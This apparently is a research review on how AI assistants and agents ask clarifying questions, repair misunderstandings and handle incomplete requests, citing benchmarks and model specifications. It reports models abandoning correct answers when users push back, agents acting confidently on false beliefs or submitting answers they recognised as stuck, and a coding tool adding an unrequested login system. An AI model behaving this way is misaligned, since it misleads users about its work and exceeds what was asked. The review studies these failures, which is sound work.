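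Questioning an assistant's answer often didn't help. GPT-4o initially handled 41 of every 100 unsolvable problems correctly. After a follow-up question, it corrected about three to six of its 59 wrong answers but changed four to six of the 41 right ones to wrong ones. With DeepSeek's model, the effect depended on whether the problem was solvable. Per 100 unsolvable problems, it responded to "Are you sure?" by correcting about 40 of its 82 wrong answers and spoiling only two of its 18 right ones. Per 100 solvable problems, it responded to the same question by correcting about three wrong answers and spoiling 41 right ones. A user who doesn't already know whether the first answer was right can't tell whether questioning it made it better or worse.

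Some of the paper's figures for the solvable problems are inconsistent. The rates above imply that DeepSeek's model was still right about 62% of the time after the follow-up questions, but the paper's summary gives 37%, and the figures for Mistral's model differ similarly. By either set of figures, both models lost many right answers.

Suggesting 36 had the greatest effect on Claude, which gave that answer to 1,127 of the 2,600 unsolvable problems. GPT-4o gave 36 no more often than it did after the other follow-ups. A user who suggests a number might have information that the problem leaves out, so accepting it can be reasonable, but the assistant should then say what it is assuming.

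The researchers didn't test people on the task, so nobody knows how often a human partner would point out the problem or back down. Their follow-ups also contained no useful information, unlike most real corrections.

### Why a wrong start is hard to undo

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when information comes late by splitting complete requests into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. One problem was to work out how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The simulated user first asked how long it would be before Jay was ready for the snowball fight, and supplied the rest over later turns.

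Suppose the user has mentioned the 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60, but not the melting. An assistant that answers at this point will say three hours. Once it learns that eight snowballs melt every hour, it has to redo the calculation rather than add something to the old answer. The net gain is 12 snowballs an hour, so reaching 60 takes five hours.

The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Splitting up the request lowered scores by an average of 39% across six kinds of task, even though a model could usually try again as each new detail arrived. When the same pieces were listed in one message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording wasn't the main problem.

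The models could still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times. Scores in the best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, to about 50 percentage points. In a smaller test with two models, the problem appeared as soon as the information was spread over two turns.

Laban and colleagues trace much of the loss to models answering too early. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, then relied on those answers when the real details arrived. Long replies made this worse, because they contained more assumptions that a model could later confuse with the user's requirements. In translation, however, the two models tested lost nothing when each message added two sentences, because new sentences didn't change the translation of the old ones.

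Restating the request helped, but the earlier conversation still lowered performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received only the list of details. It scored 76.6 when the list came at the end of a conversation that had revealed the same details one by one, and 59.1 when that conversation did not include the list. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's own replies are part of the problem. Removing those replies from the model's input, while keeping the user's messages, recovered some of the lost accuracy on mathematics problems.

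Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue instead that the loss comes from a breakdown between user and model, not from a lack of capability. They added a mediator, a component that uses patterns from past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, and this reduced the loss significantly. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may be capable of the task, misread an incomplete message, and then be misled by its own answer. The mediator also saves the user from restating the request if it guesses correctly what the user meant.

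The simulated users in Laban and colleagues' experiment kept supplying details but didn't tell the assistant that it had misunderstood. Real users often do, and an explicit correction should be easier to act on.

### Newer models

Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33%, and on Python tasks some models lost only 10–20%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the average score of ten models fell 17% when questions arrived in pieces. Letting the models retrieve documents improved their answers, but they still did worse than when they received the whole question at once.

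*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes details that users add late from explicit changes of mind. Its simulated users could reveal a missing detail, revise an earlier one (asking for a restaurant in New York and then in Brooklyn), or switch to a related task. The table shows GPT-5.5's accuracy when each kind of change happened twice in a conversation.

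| Task | All in one message | Details revealed late | Details revised | Task switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99% | 96% | 97% | 87.5% |
| Database queries | 80% | 76% | 77% | 65% |
| Searching for information | 65% | 46% | 61% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 86% | 80% | 90% | 82% |

Tack and colleagues stress the large losses, such as the fall from 99% to 80.5% in mathematics when a conversation combined all three kinds of change. The results for revised details matter most for repair, and those losses were four points or less. The rise in software was only two tasks out of 50. Late details also did little damage except in search, where accuracy fell by 19 points. These conversations contained fewer late details than many of those in the 2025 study, so the results don't show exactly how much models have improved.

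After each turn, the researchers also asked the slightly older GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. After two revisions, its answers were right 96% of the time, as judged by another model. A model that can do this is no longer getting repairs right by accident, though Pütz and Esposito might reply that stating what a user wants isn't the same as understanding it. Current models seem able to take in a clear correction, at least on tasks like these. But the user still has to notice that a correction is needed, and the test didn't include misunderstandings that the assistant had caused.

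### Finding the turn that went wrong

Sometimes the user can see that the result is wrong but not why. Morosini and colleagues developed a method called Loci for such cases. When the user rejects a proposal, Loci estimates which entry in the assistant's record of the user's wishes is likely to be wrong.

Suppose a user wants a flight that leaves "not before 6 p.m.", but the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", along with "direct" and "under $300". The user rejects the flight that the assistant proposes. Loci considers every other flight as the one the user might really want. It gives a flight more weight the better it fits the list, multiplying by, say, 0.9 for each entry that the flight satisfies and 0.1 for each that it breaks. The suspicion attached to an entry is then

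suspicion = weight of the flights that break the entry ÷ weight of all the flights

If four other flights exist, the calculation looks like this:

| Flight | Entries it breaks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, direct, $250 | Time | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Evening, direct, $280 | Time | 0.081 |
| Afternoon, one stop, $200 | Direct | 0.081 |
| Evening, one stop, $400 | All three | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 |

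The suspicion that the time is wrong is 0.163 ÷ 0.244, or 67%. It is 34% for "direct" and less than 1% for the price. These percentages can add up to more than 100 because more than one entry may be wrong.

If the suspicion about an entry is high enough, Loci drops the entry without asking the user. If the suspicion is moderate, it asks the user to confirm the entry, and otherwise it carries on with the list as it is. Morosini and colleagues tested this in a guessing game in which a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, played both sides. They also tested it on hotel, restaurant and attraction searches from MultiWOZ, into which they had inserted errors. The table gives the average number of extra questions, checks and rejected guesses needed to recover.

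| Repair method | Guessing game | MultiWOZ searches |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 41.8 | 3.2 |
| Check entries, latest first | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Loci, always check | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| Loci, always drop | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| Loci, choose between them | 8.1 | 2.6 |

In the game, checks made up 90% of the steps when Loci always checked. Choosing between checking and dropping the suspect entry saved about seven checks per repair but added about three questions and rejected guesses. In the searches, always dropping the entry took the fewest steps (1.7 questions and 0.5 rejected guesses), while always checking took 1.3 questions, 1.6 checks and 0.3 rejected guesses. Dropping does little harm there because Loci can easily ask again for a lost detail, such as which part of town the user prefers. In the game, useful information is spread over many answers and is harder to replace.

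Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation when an assistant gets lost, and they tell users to bring a full statement of the request. Starting again in the game set the work back considerably, but those restarts kept only the fact that the rejected guess was wrong, so the result does not necessarily conflict with this advice. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the assistant to write the statement. This saves typing, but the user should check the statement because the assistant may copy its original misreading into it.

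Llama was poor at finding its own mistakes. When it chose which entries to check in the game, recovery took 21.2 steps, compared with 12.5 when Loci chose. Morosini and colleagues suggest that whatever caused the model to misread an answer may also stop it from recognising the error later. They didn't test a stronger model in this role. Loci needs a complete list of the things the user might want, which exists for flights and hotels but not for cover letters. It also starts only after the user notices that something is wrong.

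## How preference training affects asking and guessing

Users would have fewer misunderstandings to repair if assistants asked more questions before answering. One proposed reason they don't is that preference training teaches them to guess. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one set of experiments, whose results are more mixed than their summary suggests.

### How a reward could discourage questions

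To collect preferences, developers show a rater a request with two replies and ask which is better. Suppose the request is "Write to my landlord about the heating." One reply is a polished letter asking for a repair. The other is the question "Do you want a repair, or some money off the rent?" The letter looks more helpful because it does the task.

A rater who didn't write the request has even less reason to choose the clarifying question over the letter. The user knows what they want from the landlord, and the letter may ask for the wrong thing. The rater has no heating problem, so a letter asking for either thing fits the request as written. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that non-expert raters looking at a single exchange mostly agree on obvious qualities such as accuracy, relevance and clarity, which favours replies that get straight to the point.

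This judgement then becomes part of the reward. In the usual procedure, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, developers train a reward model to predict which reply a rater will prefer. They then train the assistant to earn a higher predicted reward without drifting too far from the model they started with. A common formula for the prediction is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>)

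where r is the reward for a reply. If raters prefer the letter to the question 60% of the time, the letter's reward is higher by about 0.41.

A setting called β (beta) controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. If training reaches the best balance between reward and drift, then

new odds of asking = old odds of asking × e<sup>−0.41 ÷ β</sup>

With β at 0.1, the odds of asking fall by a factor of nearly 60. A model that used to ask a question in response to about one in five such requests would now do so for about one in 230. A mild preference among raters could therefore almost eliminate a behaviour, although real training may stop well short of this balance, and a model has far more than two possible replies.

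The rater also never sees what happens after the first reply, so the comparison omits the time a user spends correcting a wrong guess and reading a second answer. Some newer training methods do score later turns.

All of this assumes raters usually prefer a guess to a question. They might not if the request is obviously incomplete or the developer has told them to reward good questions.

### Models in the place of human experts

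Shaikh and colleagues ran the first direct test in their study of grounding gaps, released in 2023 and published in 2024. They replayed conversations in which people gave emotional support, taught English or asked for donations, and had a model write the expert's messages from a short instruction, such as to role-play a therapist.

In one lesson, a student says she leads her class and compares the role to being a president or mayor. The teacher asks whether she means something like a head girl. GPT-3.5's reply instead congratulates her and describes leading a class as a big responsibility.

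The table gives the share of messages that contained each grounding act, with the human expert's figure before GPT-3.5's.

| Conversations | Follow-up questions | Clarification requests | Acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9% / 10.8% | 3.1% / 0% | 12.9% / 1.1% |
| Teaching | 12.0% / 11.6% | 3.8% / 0.6% | 16.6% / 5.7% |
| Persuasion | 8.2% / 1.7% | 0.3% / 0% | 6.1% / 1.8% |

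By the study's headline figure, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. This figure is the simple average of the gaps reported for follow-up questions (64.3%), acknowledgements (83.4%) and clarification requests (84.8%), so a rare act counts as much as a common one. Adding up the acts in the table instead gives gaps of 73% in emotional support, 76% in persuasion and only 45% in teaching, where GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers.

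Much of the gap also had little to do with preventing misunderstandings. The researchers read 160 messages in which a person had used a grounding act and the model hadn't, and could classify 132. In 58, the person had acknowledged something to show empathy. An assistant that leaves this out may seem cold, but it doesn't leave the user with a mistake to correct. Another 35 messages asked for more information, and 17 kept the conversation going. Only 12 checked whether the expert had understood correctly, and 10 resolved an ambiguity.

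GPT-3.5 differs from a human expert in far more than its preference training, so this comparison can't identify a cause. Differences among OpenAI's models are suggestive. A model trained by an older procedure asked follow-up questions in 29% of its emotional-support messages, about as often as people did, while GPT-4 did so in 12%. But these models are closed, so outsiders can't tell which change in training caused the difference. The older model also asked for clarification in only 0.1% of its messages.

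### Two small models before and after preference training

To isolate the cause, Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations. They then gave it preference training on UltraFeedback, where a language model rather than people had judged the replies. They saved ten versions at regular intervals during each stage and had each version write the supporter's messages in the emotional-support conversations.

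The amount of fine-tuning did not correlate with how well the model agreed with human supporters about when to use grounding acts. More preference training was associated with lower agreement, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarification requests.

The preference data suggested a reason. Questions appeared in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. If the data contained equal numbers of preferred and rejected replies, a reply with a question was preferred about 43% of the time. This penalty is mild, but the calculation above shows that a mild penalty can be enough. However, the researchers counted every question, which would include offers such as "Would you like to know more?" and lines of dialogue in stories. Replies with questions may also have been worse in other ways.

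The researchers also tested versions of another small model, Llama 7B, whose preference training used human feedback. One version was optimised directly on pairs of replies, and another was trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of messages with each act and, in brackets, the model's agreement with the human supporter (Cohen's kappa). For the human supporters, the brackets show the agreement between two people in the separate test described earlier.

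| Supporter | Follow-up questions | Clarification requests | Acknowledgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 27.9% (0.36) | 3.1% (0.48) | 12.9% (0.29) |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 20.0% (0.18) | 0.5% (0.12) | 12.1% (0.27) |
| Mistral, then direct optimisation | 16.0% (0.15) | 0.9% (0.10) | 19.1% (0.19) |
| Llama, pretrained only | 15.6% (0.18) | 3.0% (0.14) | 15.3% (0.23) |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 15.2% (0.19) | 2.2% (0.14) | 16.7% (0.29) |
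| Llama, then direct optimisation | 11.2% (0.12) | 2.1% (0.05) | 16.1% (0.18) |
| Llama, then reinforcement learning | 12.1% (0.13) | 2.6% (0.07) | 14.1% (0.20) |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the share of Mistral's messages with any grounding act rose from 33% to 36% after preference training, which contradicts their claim that preference training reduced grounding acts in every model and with every method they looked at. Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions but made more acknowledgements and clarification requests. Llama also asked for clarification slightly more often after reinforcement learning.

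The changes in clarification requests are too small to be strong evidence either way. Across about 1,100 supporter messages, Mistral went from roughly five requests to ten, and Llama from 25 to 28.

Agreement with people fell for all three acts in both models, but for different reasons. Kappa, the measure of agreement, depends on both how often a model uses an act and where it does so. The rates and kappa imply that about 45% of Mistral's follow-up questions came where the human supporter had also asked one, both before and after preference training. Kappa fell for these questions because Mistral asked fewer of them. The matching share of its acknowledgements fell from 37% to 27%, so their placement got worse. Mistral matched only two or three of the human clarification requests before or after training. Kappa fell for these requests because Mistral made about five more in other places, where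 a question may still have been reasonable.

The drop in follow-up questions is the most consistent evidence for the proposed mechanism. They fell by about a fifth in Mistral, a quarter in Llama after direct optimisation, and a fifth in Llama after reinforcement learning. The Llama results also weaken the objection that Mistral's preference data came from a model, because Llama was trained on human preferences and its follow-up questions still became less common.

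But about three-quarters or more of the gap between the models and people in how often they asked questions was there before preference training. Human supporters asked a question of either kind in 31% of their messages. Mistral did so in about 21% after fine-tuning and 17% after preference training. For Llama, the figure was 19% after pretraining, 17% after fine-tuning, and 13% or 15% after preference training.

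The correlations are also less certain than they look. The ten preference-trained versions came from a single training run, and neighbouring versions tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than ten separate models would. The researchers also began preference training from the fine-tuned version that agreed best with people. Part of its lead was probably luck, so later versions could agree less with people even if preference training did no harm. For Mistral's clarification requests, the fall in kappa from 0.12 to 0.10 is much smaller than the margins of error of 0.16 and 0.13.

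The setting also limits how far the results apply. Supporters ask many of their questions to show interest, so preference training might affect questions about an unclear request differently. The models were small ones from 2023 that role-played a therapist and had a fraction of the training that a current assistant receives.

### Other reasons why assistants guess

Length could explain part of the effect even if raters have nothing against questions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a bias towards wordy replies among the problems that preference training can amplify, and Shaikh and colleagues cite earlier research in which such training made responses longer. Clarification requests are among the shortest useful replies, so a reward that favours length will count against them, as it does against one-line answers.

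The two explanations lead to different predictions. If raters dislike questions, training should remove them wherever they occur in a reply. If raters like length, training could leave questions in place when they follow a full answer. It would also encourage the model to over-respond, for example by writing one letter asking the landlord for a repair and another asking for a rent reduction. The frequent over-responses in the chat logs fit this explanation, although assistants may also over-respond because writing at length takes them very little effort. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking raters to compare questions with equally short answers. They could also remove the effect of length from the reward, repeat the training, and see whether the model asks more questions.

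The examples used for fine-tuning may matter too. The assistant asks a question in only 11.83% of UltraChat samples, so a model that learned to imitate them would nearly always answer rather than ask. The absence of a correlation with the amount of fine-tuning doesn't rule this out, because Mistral could have picked up the habit before the researchers saved the first version. They don't report results for Mistral before fine-tuning, but they do for Llama, whose rate of clarification requests fell from 3.0% to 2.2% during fine-tuning. This was a larger drop than the one during direct optimisation afterwards, though it amounts to only eight or nine messages.

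Developers also train current assistants heavily with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. A mathematics problem normally contains everything needed to solve it, and a reply that asks a question gets no reward because it contains no solution to check. Developers who compare versions of a model on fully specified benchmarks will tend to favour versions that answer at once. Both practices could make models more likely to guess without any rater expressing a preference. Reinforcement learning can just as well encourage clarifying questions if developers reward them directly, as *SpeakRL* (2025) does.

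Finally, companies add instructions to the models in their products, which might include being quick or avoiding interruptions. Such instructions can't explain the results for Mistral and Llama, which the researchers ran themselves. They could affect the logs, though, since a single instruction to ask about ambiguity greatly changed GPT-5.4's behavior in tests by Dutta and colleagues.

No published study appears to separate these causes in models from 2025 or 2026. *Let Me Clarify* (October 2026) describes clarifying behaviour as still scarce in practice, which fits the tests of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But when Luo and colleagues made models choose between asking and answering, several large ones asked too many questions, which would be unlikely if training had simply taught them to avoid questions. Models may instead have learned to treat an ordinary request as a call for an answer.

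Developers are in the best position to find out which stage of training makes a model stop asking clarifying questions, because they have every intermediate version of their own models. They could give the same ambiguous requests to the versions saved after pretraining, fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and compare how often each one asks. To find out why the questions disappear, they would then need to repeat the stage responsible with one thing changed, such as the reward for length.

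### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, has favoured asking since the first version in May 2024, which listed "Ask clarifying questions when necessary" among the default behaviours, according to *Introducing the Model Spec*. By February 2025 the advice had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", as *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* records. Stating assumptions is a useful middle course between asking and silently guessing. If an assistant writes "I've assumed you want a repair" above the letter, the user can spot a wrong guess after one sentence, and doesn't have to type anything more if the guess is right.

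This advice was only a guideline, a default that context could override even if no one explicitly asked for a change. A model could therefore follow the *Spec* and still rarely ask questions, depending on what its developers considered appropriate.

In its October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) prohibited the assistant from asking about a user's intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. If the intentions were unclear and there was no other reason to refuse, the assistant should assume the best and help. In one example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. A good reply gives the volume with a brief note about safety, and asking whether the user plans to build the bomb counts as a violation. That question would probably achieve little, since anyone with such a plan could deny it, and it would make innocent users justify themselves.

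The same version favoured checking before an action that might do harm. In another example, a user asks the assistant to analyse customer feedback and post a summary on a public blog. The good reply asks the user to approve a plan that includes removing identifying details and showing the user a draft. Checking takes a few seconds of the user's time and could prevent an irreversible leak of private information.

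OpenAI rewrote the *Spec* on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. The *Spec* now centres on five values, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation.

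*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI's new advice that a model given an unclear request should cover all the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification as needed. The model should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. New guidance has it adapt to what it knows about the user, without letting that override the details of a request. It could then ask fewer questions, for instance if the user mentioned last week that they wanted money off the rent. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this would undermine the user's own choices.

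An answer that covers every possibility can take users more time than answering a question would, as in the timed example. The advice to cover every possibility therefore suits short answers much better than long ones. It could also reinforce any habit of over-responding that a model has already learned from its reward.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states a general preference for good values and judgement over strict rules and procedures. Anthropic wants Claude to understand its situation so well that it could work out any necessary rules itself. Under this approach, Claude would handle an unclear request by weighing the likely harm of a wrong guess against the trouble of answering a question. Claude would have to learn that judgement in training, so the approach depends heavily on whether training exposes Claude to the consequences of its guesses.

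If the proposed mechanism is right, assistants guess in spite of their developers' written advice. OpenAI can look for such gaps with the tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), which measure how well its models follow the *Spec*. When OpenAI published the October version, it acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, and Constantin reports that the company is testing new training methods to teach them the five values.

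## Assistants that carry out long tasks on their own

Developers call an assistant that carries out long tasks on its own an *agent*. It uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses each step itself until it finishes or stops to ask a question. An agent that spends an hour building a program can't sensibly build one for every possible meaning of an unclear request, because the user would then have several programs to inspect.

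Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it finds out that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. In a chat, the user might have spotted the mistake in seconds. Any chart or summary the agent has based on the table will also be wrong, though it may look reasonable. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a method for choosing a coding agent's questions, makes the same point about software: later work builds on the unnoticed assumption, so correcting it takes more and more effort. The user may have to search through a large amount of work for a mistake that a short question would have prevented.

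Questions also become more disruptive, because the user may have left. If the user starts a job and leaves for an hour, and the agent asks a question five minutes in, the work can stop for 55 minutes. A user who has moved on to something else has to stop and remember what the job was about.

### When an answer still helps

Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly a missing detail becomes less useful to an agent. They gave agents tasks with one detail removed, then supplied it at different points, from 10% to 90% of the number of actions the agent needed when it had the full request. The table shows the share of tasks agents solved in at least one of three attempts.

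| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | In the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, short tool-using tasks | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Goal, software repairs | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Data source, short tool-using tasks | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Data source, software repairs | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

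Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first tenth of the work, and that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. Their figures support this only for the short tasks, which took 6 to 20 actions, so the first tenth was just the first action or two. In software repairs, even supplying the goal 90% of the way through raised the success rate from 46% to 71%, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code once it knows the goal. Each result covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. In a third group of tasks, set in a simulated company, agents failed too often for the timing of clarification to show a clear effect.

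Agents still wasted work when answers came late. In software repairs, the average number of actions that a fully informed agent wouldn't have taken rose from 0.7 to 10.4 as the agent received the missing detail later.

The researchers also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

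### HiL-Bench

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) at the company Scale AI, describes the most detailed test of whether agents ask when they need to. The test has 300 tasks, half of them changes to existing software and half database queries. Human experts edited each task to include three to five *blockers*, which are missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. For example, one database task refers to "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

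Agents could ask a simulated colleague, played by a language model, for help and were instructed to do so when they couldn't find something out themselves. The colleague supplied a detail only if the question targeted a particular blocker, and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

Most blockers appear only once the agent is working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and its documentation, but 11% when it could only read the request.

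The benchmark's main score, *Ask-F1*, applies the F1 score to an agent's questions, balancing needed ones against needless ones. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and *recall* is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. Then

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers. The third row below is the researchers' own example of an agent that asks too much.

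| Questions asked | Blockers resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 40% | 57% |
| 6 | 4 | 67% | 80% | 73% |
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 100% | 18% |

Only the agent in the last row has everything it needs to finish the task, yet it scores far below the agent that asked two questions. Ask-F1 therefore measures how well an agent chooses its questions, and can't replace the success rate. It also doesn't account for how long each question takes to answer or whether the user is still there to answer it.

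In the study's main result, four leading models solved 75–89% of tasks when they had complete information and 4–24% when they had to judge when to ask. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The next table gives the database result before the software result.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
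| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 55% / 57% | 14% / 24% | 22% / 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 54% / 52% | 23% / 27% | 32% / 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 36% / 48% | 59% / 36% | 45% / 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 54% / 26% | 61% / 35% | 58% / 30% |

The design of these tasks makes a steep fall in success likely. Elfeki and colleagues rejected any blocker that an agent could get past with a sensible default, and kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking. An agent also has to resolve every blocker to succeed. Claude resolved 61% of the blockers in database tasks, which had about four each. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each one, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts (0.61⁴), and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, close to the 39% it achieved. Missing about two blockers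 in five is therefore enough to explain the fall from 91%. The results show that agents missed many questions they had to ask, but they don't measure how often agents fail on ordinary requests, where a guess is often good enough.

The model families failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked only one or two questions per task and mostly went wrong by acting confidently on false beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used a measure of economic resilience, although according to the documentation the database had no such measure. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, about two-thirds of which were unnecessary, but only 2.7 per software task. Claude chose its questions best on the database tasks, but on the software tasks it asked 4.7 questions per task, and only about a quarter of them were needed.

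The researchers also describe Claude as recognising that it was stuck and submitting an answer anyway in one class of failures. They counted nine such runs out of 20 (45%) when Claude had nobody to ask, and eight out of 20 when it could ask.

Elfeki and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They scored each question separately instead of rewarding Ask-F1 directly, because a single score at the end gives a model little to learn from. Each question aimed at an unresolved blocker added 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end, they also added the share of blockers the model had found. In a task with four blockers, one more useful question therefore added 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, more than the penalty for five needless ones, so the reward strongly favoured asking.

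Training on 120 database tasks raised the model's Ask-F1 on new database tasks from 18% to 46%, and the share it solved from 11% to 24%. Separate training on software tasks raised Ask-F1 from 4% to 21% and the share solved from 1% to 7%. Each version also improved, though by less, on the kind of task it hadn't trained on, which suggests it learned something general about noticing gaps. But each kind had only 30 test tasks, so the rise from 11% to 24% amounts to about four more solved tasks.

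Newer agents do much better. In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranking in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 solved 80% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 solved 77% and GPT-6 Astra solved 65%. Some of the improvement may come from a change in the testing, because the ranking lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 38%, while the original paper reported 24%. Still, the best score is about twice that 38%. By the same rough calculation as before, an agent that solves 80% of tasks must be resolving about 80% of blockers.

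Agents may ask fewer questions when a task is less obviously a test of whether they ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), agents operate a computer for simulated users with different personalities, who often leave out requirements when they want information. GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of its runs on these tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while no other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about something the user had left out and 53% were about something the user had already said, though some of the latter may have been confirmations the user wanted. The simulated users were also unreliable, adding details that weren't part of the task in 78% of their answers and contradicting the task in 9%.

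### Repair in software projects

The aftermath of an agent's mistake is harder to test, because it depends on what the user can do about the mistake. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) studied 18 published accounts by people who had tried to fix something an AI system had made for them. Thirteen were about software, and the writers ranged from a development manager to people who had never written code.

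Users repaired misunderstandings by rewording their requests, giving instructions about how to proceed (such as telling the assistant to ask for approval before each change), and supplying material such as sketches or saved copies of a file that used to work. Peldi Guilizzoni, founder of a company that makes a tool for sketching screen layouts, failed to get the interface he wanted with six written prompts, then succeeded within two prompts after attaching a sketch.

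Sato argues that the sketch helped because it set conditions the result could meet or fail, such as where the columns went. Users can also set such conditions in words, as Valko did when he fixed a persistent fault by asking for a test that would prove the repair had worked. Sajor, a graphic designer who couldn't code, kept pasting in error messages, which show that something failed but not what success would look like.

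One account includes a log of 195 prompts. Nine in a row are about one bug, a selection that vanished when the user clicked on a neighbouring panel. The user wrote seven short prompts to say that the bug was still there, one to describe when it happened, and the last to report that it was gone. Evidently the user mainly kept trying the program and reporting the result, which an agent able to operate the program could do itself.

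Fixes often didn't last. In five of the 13 software projects, repairs repeatedly broke something else. In four, an earlier fix disappeared, and in four, the user abandoned the current version and started over. Several authors blamed the lost fixes on the AI system rewriting whole files. Sato tested this in 30 short conversations with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5, and the models kept the user's rule about storing money as whole numbers in all 23 conversations he could judge. But the programs were only 40 to 100 lines long, so the models may behave differently on larger projects.

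In two cases, users received help they couldn't use. When developer friends reviewed Sajor's program, one suggested descriptive class names, which are labels in the code, and Sajor successfully passed this on to the AI tool. But when the same friend said the styling was "inlined", Sajor couldn't tell whether the problem was in the code or in how she had uploaded it. Colban, a beginner, received complete code from the AI tool but couldn't read it well enough to see what was broken or say what to change. She rebuilt her project three times, the first time because the tool had added a second login system she hadn't asked for.

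Sato calls this an *integration bottleneck* and presents it only as a possibility worth studying, because the evidence is two people's own accounts. People who publish detailed records of their repairs are probably also better at repairing than most. Still, the cases suggest a limit on clarification requests. Sajor couldn't have answered a question about whether to inline the styling, but she might have been able to choose between two versions of the page if she had seen them.

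### Asking everything at the start

Users are most likely to be available before the work begins, so an agent can save them trouble by asking its questions then. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs from Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent could look through the project files and question a simulated client for as long as it chose, but then had to build the software with no further help.

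| Model | Solved without asking | Solved after asking | Solved with complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

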